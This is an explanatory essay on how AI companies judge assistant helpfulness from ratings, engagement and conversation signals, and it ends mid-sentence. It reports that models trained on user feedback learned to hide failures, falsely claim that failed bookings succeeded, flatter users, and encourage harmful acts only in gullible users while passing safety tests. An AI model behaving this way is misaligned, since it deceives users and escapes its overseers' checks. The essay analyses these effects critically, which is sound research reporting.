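Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 help, 250 fail without the user noticing, and 150 fail visibly. Users who think they were helped click thumbs-up 4% of the time, so those 850 answers get 34 thumbs-ups. Users who see a failure click thumbs-down 10% of the time, so those 150 answers get 15 thumbs-downs. So 34 of the 49 votes, or 69%, are positive.

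The positive share of votes (69%) is a poor estimate of how many users were helped, because of two errors that partly cancel out. Dissatisfied people vote more readily, so the figure is lower than the share of users who think they were helped (85%). But many of those users are mistaken, and only 60% of all users were actually helped.

Suppose the company changes the model so that 100 of the visible failures go unnoticed. Perhaps the model writes more confidently, or no longer says when it isn't sure which country's rules apply. The assistant now gets 38 thumbs-ups and 5 thumbs-downs, and the positive share rises to 88%, though it hasn't helped anyone more than before. The table compares this with other changes the company might have made.

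| Change to the model | Answers that help | Unnoticed failures | Visible failures | Votes up / down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 250 | 150 | 34 / 15 | 69% |
| It hides 100 visible failures | 600 | 350 | 50 | 38 / 5 | 88% |
| It fixes 100 visible failures | 700 | 250 | 50 | 38 / 5 | 88% |
| It fixes 100 unnoticed failures | 700 | 150 | 150 | 34 / 15 | 69% |
| It admits 100 unnoticed failures | 600 | 150 | 250 | 30 / 25 | 55% |

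Hiding a failure earns exactly as much as fixing it. Fixing a failure that nobody had noticed earns nothing, and admitting one lowers the score. If *v* is the number of visible failures per 1,000 answers, the positive share is

0.04(1000 − *v*) / (0.04(1000 − *v*) + 0.10*v*).

The number of people who were helped doesn't appear in this formula, so no quantity of votes would reveal it.

An A/B test wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only confirm that the new model's answers earn better votes.

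In this example, every thumbs-down marks a real failure, but 10 of the 34 original thumbs-ups are for answers that failed. After the model hides its failures, 14 of the 38 thumbs-ups are for failed answers. A company that trains on the thumbs-ups would also reward those answers.

### Training a model on clicks

Williams and colleagues found that training on user ratings can produce this kind of hiding. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, selected those with especially positive or negative ratings, and trained the model on them with KTO. They stopped when the ratings no longer rose.

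They used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In one kind, a user asks the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Other times it kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

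In therapy-like conversations, people said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them. When others were undecided about a harmful act and asked for advice, the chatbot came to leave out the drawbacks. It also agreed more and more strongly with people who asked political questions, however extreme their views. These changes appeared within a few rounds.

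At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, since many people know that validation isn't what they need. So the researchers made most of the users independent-minded and gave the rest character descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this earned the most reward. A paid annotator is harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its reply.

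An average would be a poor way to detect this, since 98% of the conversations look fine. The researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores didn't differ from the original's. To prevent the problem, they tried mixing in safety data, even up to 75% of the training examples, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour while improving scores on the safety tests. Using an LLM grader to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. But in the booking task, it stopped the false claims of success and left the model steering people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

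The experiment had no real users, and the researchers call the set-up for undecided users unrealistic. They got similar results when they repeated the work with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but both model families date from 2024 and are much weaker than the assistants of 2026. Williams and colleagues argue that a stronger training method would only make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but newer models may also have safety training that is harder to undo. The researchers also trained on ratings alone, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with other signals. The experiment shows what a model can learn from clicks when a few users reward harm, but not how often deployed assistants have learned it.

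### The GPT-4o update

Something milder happened to ChatGPT's real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since releasing it in May 2024. The April update changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things, and added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

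Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed.

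The update passed most of OpenAI's checks. It generally did well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others worried more about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and although OpenAI had discussed the risk internally, its release checks didn't test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

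OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had helped cause the problem and also helped reveal it, but only after the update had reached everyone.

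The good A/B results aren't surprising, since someone pleased to hear that their angry letter is perfect has no failure to report. There had been other signs of trouble before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that in March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those people would presumably have given it a thumbs-up.

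OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would now give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes would have been useful in April, since testers had already noticed a problem that didn't show up in the ratings. But the experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that there was an easy fix and thought ending sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

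In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The post didn't explain either change, so outsiders couldn't tell from it how much a thumbs-up still counted in training.

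## Engagement as a sign of value

Most people never rate the assistant, but the company logs every visit. It knows when the tenant opened the assistant, how many messages she sent and whether she came back the next day. Unlike ratings, these records cover everyone who uses the product, but they are weaker evidence that anyone was helped.

### What companies count

An engagement metric is a count of use. Companies commonly rely on these:

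- **Daily and monthly active users** (DAU and MAU) are the numbers of different people who use a product at least once in a day or a month.
- **Retention** is the share of users who are still using the product after a set time, such as a week.
- **Session length** is how long one visit lasts.
- **Messages per user** is how much each person writes to the assistant in a given period.

If the tenant uses the assistant on two days in March, she counts once toward that month's monthly active users (MAU) and once toward the daily active users (DAU) on each of those days.

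Social media companies used engagement counts long before AI assistants existed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most such platforms order the posts in a feed mainly by predicting what each user will click, like or watch. They test changes on a sample of users for a week or two, and often keep a separate group on the old version for six to twelve months to measure longer-term effects. A typical company-wide goal is the number of daily active users.

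OpenAI started counting in a similar way in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times (reprinted in Khaleej Times) that this was controversial because colleagues had previously cared about whether a demonstration impressed people. The press now compares assistants with social apps by the same kind of measure. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in three years, while TikTok, Instagram and others took five to eight.

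### When coming back is good evidence

The case for these metrics is that people return to what serves them. They know their own lives, have limited time, and can stop whenever they like. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. OpenAI uses it in its August 2025 post, arguing that people who return daily, weekly or monthly must find ChatGPT useful, and that people it genuinely helps will keep subscribing.

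Repeated use is a sound sign of an assistant's value under certain conditions. The need has to recur, and the person has to be able to see whether the last answer worked, have somewhere else to go, and stand by the choice to return on reflection. An accountant who asks an assistant for spreadsheet formulas every day meets all of these conditions, since a wrong formula shows up quickly and she can always ask a colleague. If she stops using the assistant, the company that provides it should worry. A tenant who asks for help with a deposit letter meets few of them. She may need such a letter once in five years, she can't easily tell a sound legal argument from an unsound one, and the alternative may be a lawyer she can't afford.

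Evidence from social media suggests that return visits over a long period are more informative than clicks. In 2012 YouTube began to optimise for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, and retention rose in the long term. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for poor content such as clickbait. After a month this group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active, according to the sources that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

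Even long-term retention is weak evidence of how people's lives are going. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary.) A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between users who had a major change to the feed and a group that had gone without it for six months. The workshop's participants warn against taking such results as proof that platforms do no harm, partly because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

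### Users who stay longer than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model mathematically what happens when people make choices they don't endorse. In their opening example, a party guest eats nearly all the chips in a bowl, and the host refills it to make the guest happy. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

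In their model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, it gains nothing from further items, but with probability *p* each time, system 1 carries on to the next one anyway. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. While system 2 is interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. The expected number of items in a session is then

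*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected benefit to the person is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the items the person wanted, and the second covers the ones that system 1 added. The added items make the session longer and the person worse off. System 2 decides whether to visit, so the person stays away if *S* would be negative.

The table uses made-up values, with *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1.

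| What the platform offers | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Content that interests system 2 for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moreish content | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish content | 0.90 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Still more moreish content | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | Stays away |

The second and fourth rows have sessions of the same length, but one person benefits a good deal and the other gets nothing. The platform can't tell them apart because it sees only the length. The fourth row also shows the central result. If a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user no benefit. The platform's figures improve steadily up to that point, but making the content any more moreish causes the person to quit cold turkey.

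Moreish content isn't always bad in this model, because something that appeals to system 1 may also be more enjoyable on reflection. In that case, engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that wants its users to be happy but mistakes their behaviour for their preferences, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

In the model, a return visit is better evidence than a long session, since system 2 decides whether to return. But a return visit shows only that the benefit isn't negative, and the people in the second and third rows would both come back. The model also assumes that people can estimate fairly accurately what a visit is worth to them, which is reasonable for funny videos but much less so for legal letters. Because the paper is theoretical, it can't show how often real products end up in the fourth row.

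### Asking people what they wanted to see

One way to check whether engagement is a sign of value is to ask users and compare their answers with what the algorithm chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

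Twitter users preferred the algorithm's tweets to the most recent ones by only 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet people whom Twitter had assigned to a chronological feed in a long-running experiment saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Someone looking only at use would conclude that users strongly preferred the algorithm's ranking.

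Milli and colleagues then rebuilt each person's feed from the ten tweets they had said they most wanted. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because people had left out tweets from the other political side. The amount of hostility towards that side stayed about the same, so what people say they want can have faults too. The exercise covered only about twenty tweets per person, around half of which the engagement ranking had picked, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

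Platforms have run such surveys themselves, and five of the seven at the workshop were already using people's answers about individual posts. They learned several practical things:

- A survey goes to a random sample of people and posts, whereas a small minority of users supplies most of the clicks and likes.
- Wording matters a great deal. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get noticeably different answers.
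- On a five-point scale, nearly everyone answers 4 or 5. YouTube responded with options that ran from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".
- Few people answer, so platforms train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which is weak.

Even weak predictions can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their surveys was associated with better long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. An AI company could put a similar question to a random sample of its users, which would avoid the bias from who chooses to click. But the tenant would still be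 answering before she heard back from her landlord.

### A solved problem can end the visit

Engagement is harder to interpret for an assistant than for a feed, because people usually open a feed to spend time on it but often ask an assistant for help so they can get on with something else. Workshop participants thought effort was a good sign on social media, and that someone who writes a long comment is more likely to stay with the platform than someone who writes a short one. A long message to an assistant may instead mean that the assistant missed something the user already said, as when the tenant has to explain for the third time that she rents in Scotland.

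Suppose a company tests two versions of its assistant on tenants who want a deposit letter. Version A writes a usable letter on the first attempt for 80% of them, and version B for 40%. Tenants who get a usable letter on the first attempt send two messages, the request and a thank-you, while the others send eight because they have to keep correcting the letter. Users of version A then send 3.2 messages each on average and users of version B send 5.6, so version B gets 75% more engagement even though it is worse at writing the letter.

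Now suppose that people who get a bad letter give up after a single message. The averages become 1.8 for version A and 1.4 for version B, so the better version has more engagement. The company can't tell whether more messages are a good or bad sign unless it knows how patient its users are, and patience probably varies with how badly they need the money.

Return visits are ambiguous too. The tenant may come back because the landlord refused to pay, or because he paid and she now trusts the assistant to look over her next lease. If she never returns, she may not need another letter, or she may have decided that the assistant is useless. A company could tell some of these cases apart by what she asks about when she returns, but it would have to read the conversation.

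OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about how long they stay. It added that ChatGPT can now complete some tasks, such as booking a doctor's appointment, while the user is away from the app. In such cases, session length is almost no guide to how much ChatGPT helped.

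### Training on hearts

A company can also use engagement metrics to decide which other signals to trust when training its model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users add by pressing and holding a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose hearts because there were still enough of them at Meta's scale, their meaning seemed clear, and they were correlated with retention.

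To check the last point, they counted a new user as retained if the person was active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. They then compared retention with the person's first-day activity, adjusting for things like how many messages the person had sent. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of returning. The same rise went with 5% higher odds for thumbs-ups and 7% lower odds for thumbs-downs. Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is. If 30% of newcomers who heart no replies on the first day return, 8% higher odds means that about 31.6% of otherwise similar newcomers who heart one reply in ten do.

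This shows that newcomers who give hearts are slightly more likely to come back, but not that the hearts, or the replies that earned them, are the reason. A person who likes chatting to the bot for company may both give more hearts and return more often, whatever it writes. Even if better replies did cause both, a model that learned to collect hearts in some other way might not increase return visits. The check also doesn't measure whether the person was better off, only whether they returned.

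A second check was more rigorous but narrower. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live A/B tests. But they found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and they recommend using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. A deposit letter that cites a repealed law would probably score about as well as a correct one.

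They then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts, and tested them on live users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments. The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

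The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with users coming back. But users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes to a person who had only just said hello, and one version kept wishing a user a wonderful day each time the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

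The live test measured hearts, not retention, so it doesn't show whether the extra hearts brought anyone back. Checking this would have been the natural next test of the original reasoning. The researchers warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict than hearts, and list them as something to explore.

### What companies say and what they track

OpenAI's public position has been fairly consistent. The August 2025 post says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements for some users in the United States, its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that user trust would come before revenue.

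These promises are about time spent, so they leave OpenAI free to pursue return visits. The August post says OpenAI watches return visits, and press reports suggest it has pursued them hard. The New York Times reported that the share of people coming back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that the GPT-4o update OpenAI later withdrew for flattering users had stood out in A/B tests, partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

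This is consistent, and preferring return visits to minutes is also defensible, since a return is more likely to be a considered choice. But the April update shows how return visits can mislead, because people who enjoy hearing that their ideas are brilliant have a reason to come back. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", but a count of daily users can't distinguish healthy use from unhealthy use. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

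Advertising may make the promise about time harder to keep, because more time in the product usually means more chances to show an advertisement. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that this looked like the hardest of OpenAI's advertising pledges to keep. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the same figures can be interpreted in opposite ways. Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress* gives estimates from the analytics firm Apptopia that daily time per active user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May 2026, soon after the advertising test began. Digiday treats the fall as a problem for a growing advertising business. By the reasoning of OpenAI's own post, it could be good news if people were finishing their tasks sooner, but they could also have been taking their questions to a competitor.

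In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions, and how they make money from engagement. Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of that harm, though companies tend to have the figure readily available.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, from October 2026, leads with an engagement figure. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours in a row. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that over 80% of those who did had made at least one request related to learning. A single homework question in three hours would be enough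 to count, so this isn't much reassurance. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. To credit the reminder, one would need to know how many similar conversations end within five minutes without it. OpenAI could find out by temporarily withholding the reminder from a random group of teenagers, though it might be reluctant to do so.

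On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests in which it had created more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The version of ChatGPT for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all, and didn't reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI replied that the tests didn't reflect how its safeguards work, because linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The usage figures can't help settle this dispute, since a ten-minute conversation about suicide fits within an average of under 15 minutes a day.

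## Signals in conversations and aggregate usage data

To find out whether a short conversation helped someone, a company has to look at what the person and the assistant wrote. People have too many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude for staff to read, and they expect some privacy, so developers usually have an LLM grader read them instead. The grader looks for implicit signals, which are evidence of success or failure in what users write or do without being asked for their opinion.

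### The next message as a verdict

The usual method treats each user message as a judgment of the reply before it. A developer gives a grader a set of conversations, instructions, and perhaps a few examples, and the grader labels every user message after the first. The developer then adds up the labels over thousands or millions of conversations to compare models or topics, or uses them as training data.

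Liu and colleagues used six labels from earlier research. The table applies them to messages the tenant might send after seeing a first draft of her deposit letter.

| The tenant's next message | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, thank you" | Praise | Positive |
| Her first request again, in other words | Rephrasing | Negative |
| "That's not right" | Pointing out an error | Negative |
| "No, I rent in Scotland" | Pointing out an error and correcting it | Negative |
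| "What deadline should I give him?" | Asking for clarification | Negative |
| "Now write one to my bank" | No feedback | None |

Some of these verdicts are doubtful. The tenant's question about the deadline may mean that the letter left something out, or that a good letter made her think about the next step. The method also can't grade the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it. It therefore misses cases where she gives up and closes the window, and it probably misses the letter she sends.

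### Feedback as training data

Liu and colleagues studied two public collections of conversations. In WildChat, people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, and two of them labelled about half of these separately. Their agreement on telling positive, negative and no feedback apart was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means complete agreement.

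The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations. Much of it was negative, and praise was rare.

The grader, GPT-4o-mini, did much worse than the people. When it read whole conversations, it found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only about 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. The researchers therefore used their own labels to count how often feedback occurs at each stage of a conversation. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

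Praise is also risky to train on. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers looked at examples and found people praising a model for answering improper requests that it might have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised reply would reward some of these answers.

Liu and colleagues took replies that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them, either from scratch or using the complaint. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten replies at a time. For comparison, they also trained the models on rewrites of randomly chosen replies. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores for Vicuna trained on WildChat data. The two tests use different scales.

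| Training data | Short questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Random replies, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Replies with complaints, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint gave the best result on short questions and the worst on longer ones. Across both models and both collections, it did better than random replies in three of four cases on the short questions and worse in all four on the longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the questions less closely.

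Another of their results supports this explanation. In the LMSYS data, they used a reward model to compare an answer that used the complaint with a fresh answer that ignored it. The answer that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model saw just the user's original request, but 48% when it also saw the complaint. This suggests that many users add to their request when they complain about the reply. A tenant who writes "No, I rent in Scotland" is telling the assistant that the letter was wrong, but may also be mentioning Scotland for the first time.

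### Stricter rules for coding assistants

Developers can make the labels more reliable by restricting what the grader may infer. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describes how it did this for a coding assistant. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, collected conversations between the assistant and senior engineers at the company, and had one of its own models label about 536,000 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response to it. The grader had to follow three rules:

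1. It must cite the words in the user's message that support each label, and may not speculate.
2. When the evidence is ambiguous, it should lean towards neutral.
3. It must record separately what the user expressed and whether the user was being fair. If the assistant follows an instruction correctly and the engineer rejects the result anyway, the label is negative but unreasonable.

Excluding the rounds that opened a task, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. This is far less feedback than Liu and colleagues found, partly because the Qwen rules treat doubtful cases as neutral. How often users seem satisfied therefore depends a good deal on the grader's instructions. The grader was also more confident in the negative labels than in the rest, with high confidence in 81.8% of them compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones.

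Training experiments provide evidence that these labels carry useful information. Training the model away from work that engineers had criticised and towards praised work raised its scores on all five benchmarks tested, including from 14.8% to 28.1% on a private one. Benchmarks like these mostly check whether the code works, so the improvement doesn't depend on the grader's opinion. Simply discarding the criticised work made the model worse, lowering its average on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because much of that work was still good code.

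The engineers could also tell when the code was wrong and say why, whereas a tenant who complains about her letter is more likely to object to its tone than to the law it cites.

### Signals beyond the wording

Other researchers have tried to detect satisfaction without relying on what users write about it. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) used about 2,100 conversations that crowdworkers had with an AI assistant and then rated on a five-point scale. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar numbers. From these numbers and the timing of the messages, they calculated measures such as how much the assistant repeated itself, how far the conversation drifted from the person's stated goal and how long the pauses were.

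They tested how well these measurements could pick out which of two conversations had the higher rating. Guessing would be right half the time.

| What the predictor used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Shape and timing of the conversation | 68.2% |
| An LLM grader's reading of the full transcript | 70.0% |
| Both | 80.2% |

The first two rows are too close to separate statistically, but the two predictors disagreed on 38.7% of pairs, which is why combining them helped. The grader did better on accessibility support, where people tend to say whether they are satisfied, while shape and timing did better on creative tasks.

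In one of their examples, a participant wanted to chat about what was on television. The assistant named the wrong episode, kept apologising and was slow to reply, and the participant left with "Thanks for talking to me". A grader that counts thanks would have wrongly marked this conversation as a success.

On average, people gave lower ratings to longer conversations and to ones where the assistant repeated itself. But this depended on the task. People who were brainstorming could be satisfied by a long, winding conversation that would have annoyed someone trying to fix a printer.

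Search engines have a similar problem with AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the usual results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine, where a pop-up asked people to rate the overview from 1 to 5. They then tested how well different methods predicted these ratings, mainly using the correlation between predictions and ratings, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

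Methods that used only the question and the overview predicted satisfaction poorly. Scores for how faithful the overview was to its sources had correlations with satisfaction of 0.03 to 0.08. Asking an LLM directly how satisfied the user would be gave a correlation of 0.35, and the best of these methods reached 0.37. Wang and colleagues' system reached 0.46 by also using behaviour, such as how long the overview was on screen, which results the person opened and what they searched for next. It still explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, and its predictions were wrong by more than one point on average.

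Behaviour is also hard to interpret in search with AI overviews. In ordinary search, people who spend more than 30 seconds on a page have probably found it useful. After reading an AI overview, they may spend that time looking for what the overview left out, or following up something interesting it mentioned. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model interpret each action in context before predicting a rating.

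The near-zero correlation for faithfulness may partly reflect poor scoring, but people who only read the summary also have little way of knowing whether its sources support it. A system trained to predict their satisfaction would also learn to ignore faithfulness.

### What developers' usage studies measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have applied LLM graders to much larger samples. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted messages sent to ChatGPT by topic and purpose, among other things, and estimated whether people were satisfied. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the researchers inferred satisfaction from the user's next message and labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown. A co-author writes on the blog forklightning that GPT-5 did the labelling.

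eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025. Self-expression, which includes talking about feelings, had the best ratio, at seven to one. The passage in National Review adds that the grader, like users' own feedback, favoured requests for information or advice. Agreement between two measures is reassuring, but both of these record the user's immediate reaction, so both would overrate advice that sounds right and isn't.

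It is also doubtful whether anyone can judge satisfaction from these messages. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the researchers checked their labels against human readers on 149 WildChat conversations, and that the readers barely agreed with one another about interaction quality. Kappa was 0.13, compared with 0.46 for topic. If two readers each called 80% of conversations good, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.13 would raise that only to about 72%. Chatterji and colleagues themselves acknowledged "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone" (quoted in Gooding and Grefenstette).

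The much better agreement that Liu and colleagues found is consistent with this, because their readers had an easier question. Two people can agree that "No, I rent in Scotland" is a correction and still disagree about whether the tenant ended up satisfied.

The four-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence of how many people ChatGPT satisfied. The increase over time is more informative if the grader's errors stayed the same, but it could also come from changes in who used ChatGPT or what they asked for.

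In the January report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimates whether Claude succeeded at the task, regardless of whether the user seemed pleased. Anthropic produced this and its other measures by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, according to thinkdigital.travel's *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026), which reprints the introduction. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the sample was a million conversations on Claude.ai and a million transcripts from businesses and developers who use Claude through their own software, all from November 2025.

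Claude succeeded less often at more complex tasks. The *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports a 66% success rate for tasks that require a college education. According to The Decoder, Anthropic roughly halved its forecast of AI's effect on productivity after accounting for failures, so errors in labeling tasks as successes or failures would carry over into its economic forecasts.

For the tenant, success on this measure would presumably mean that Claude wrote a usable letter. A grader can judge that from the transcript without guessing her mood, but can't tell from it what happened to the letter.

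In its March report on a week of February conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, and attributed this to habits and strategies they had developed. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would raise the success rate among experienced users.

### Who's in Charge?

In January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used LLM graders to look for harm that users might not notice. This is the Anthropic research that defines disempowerment by its effect on people's beliefs, value judgments and actions. A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

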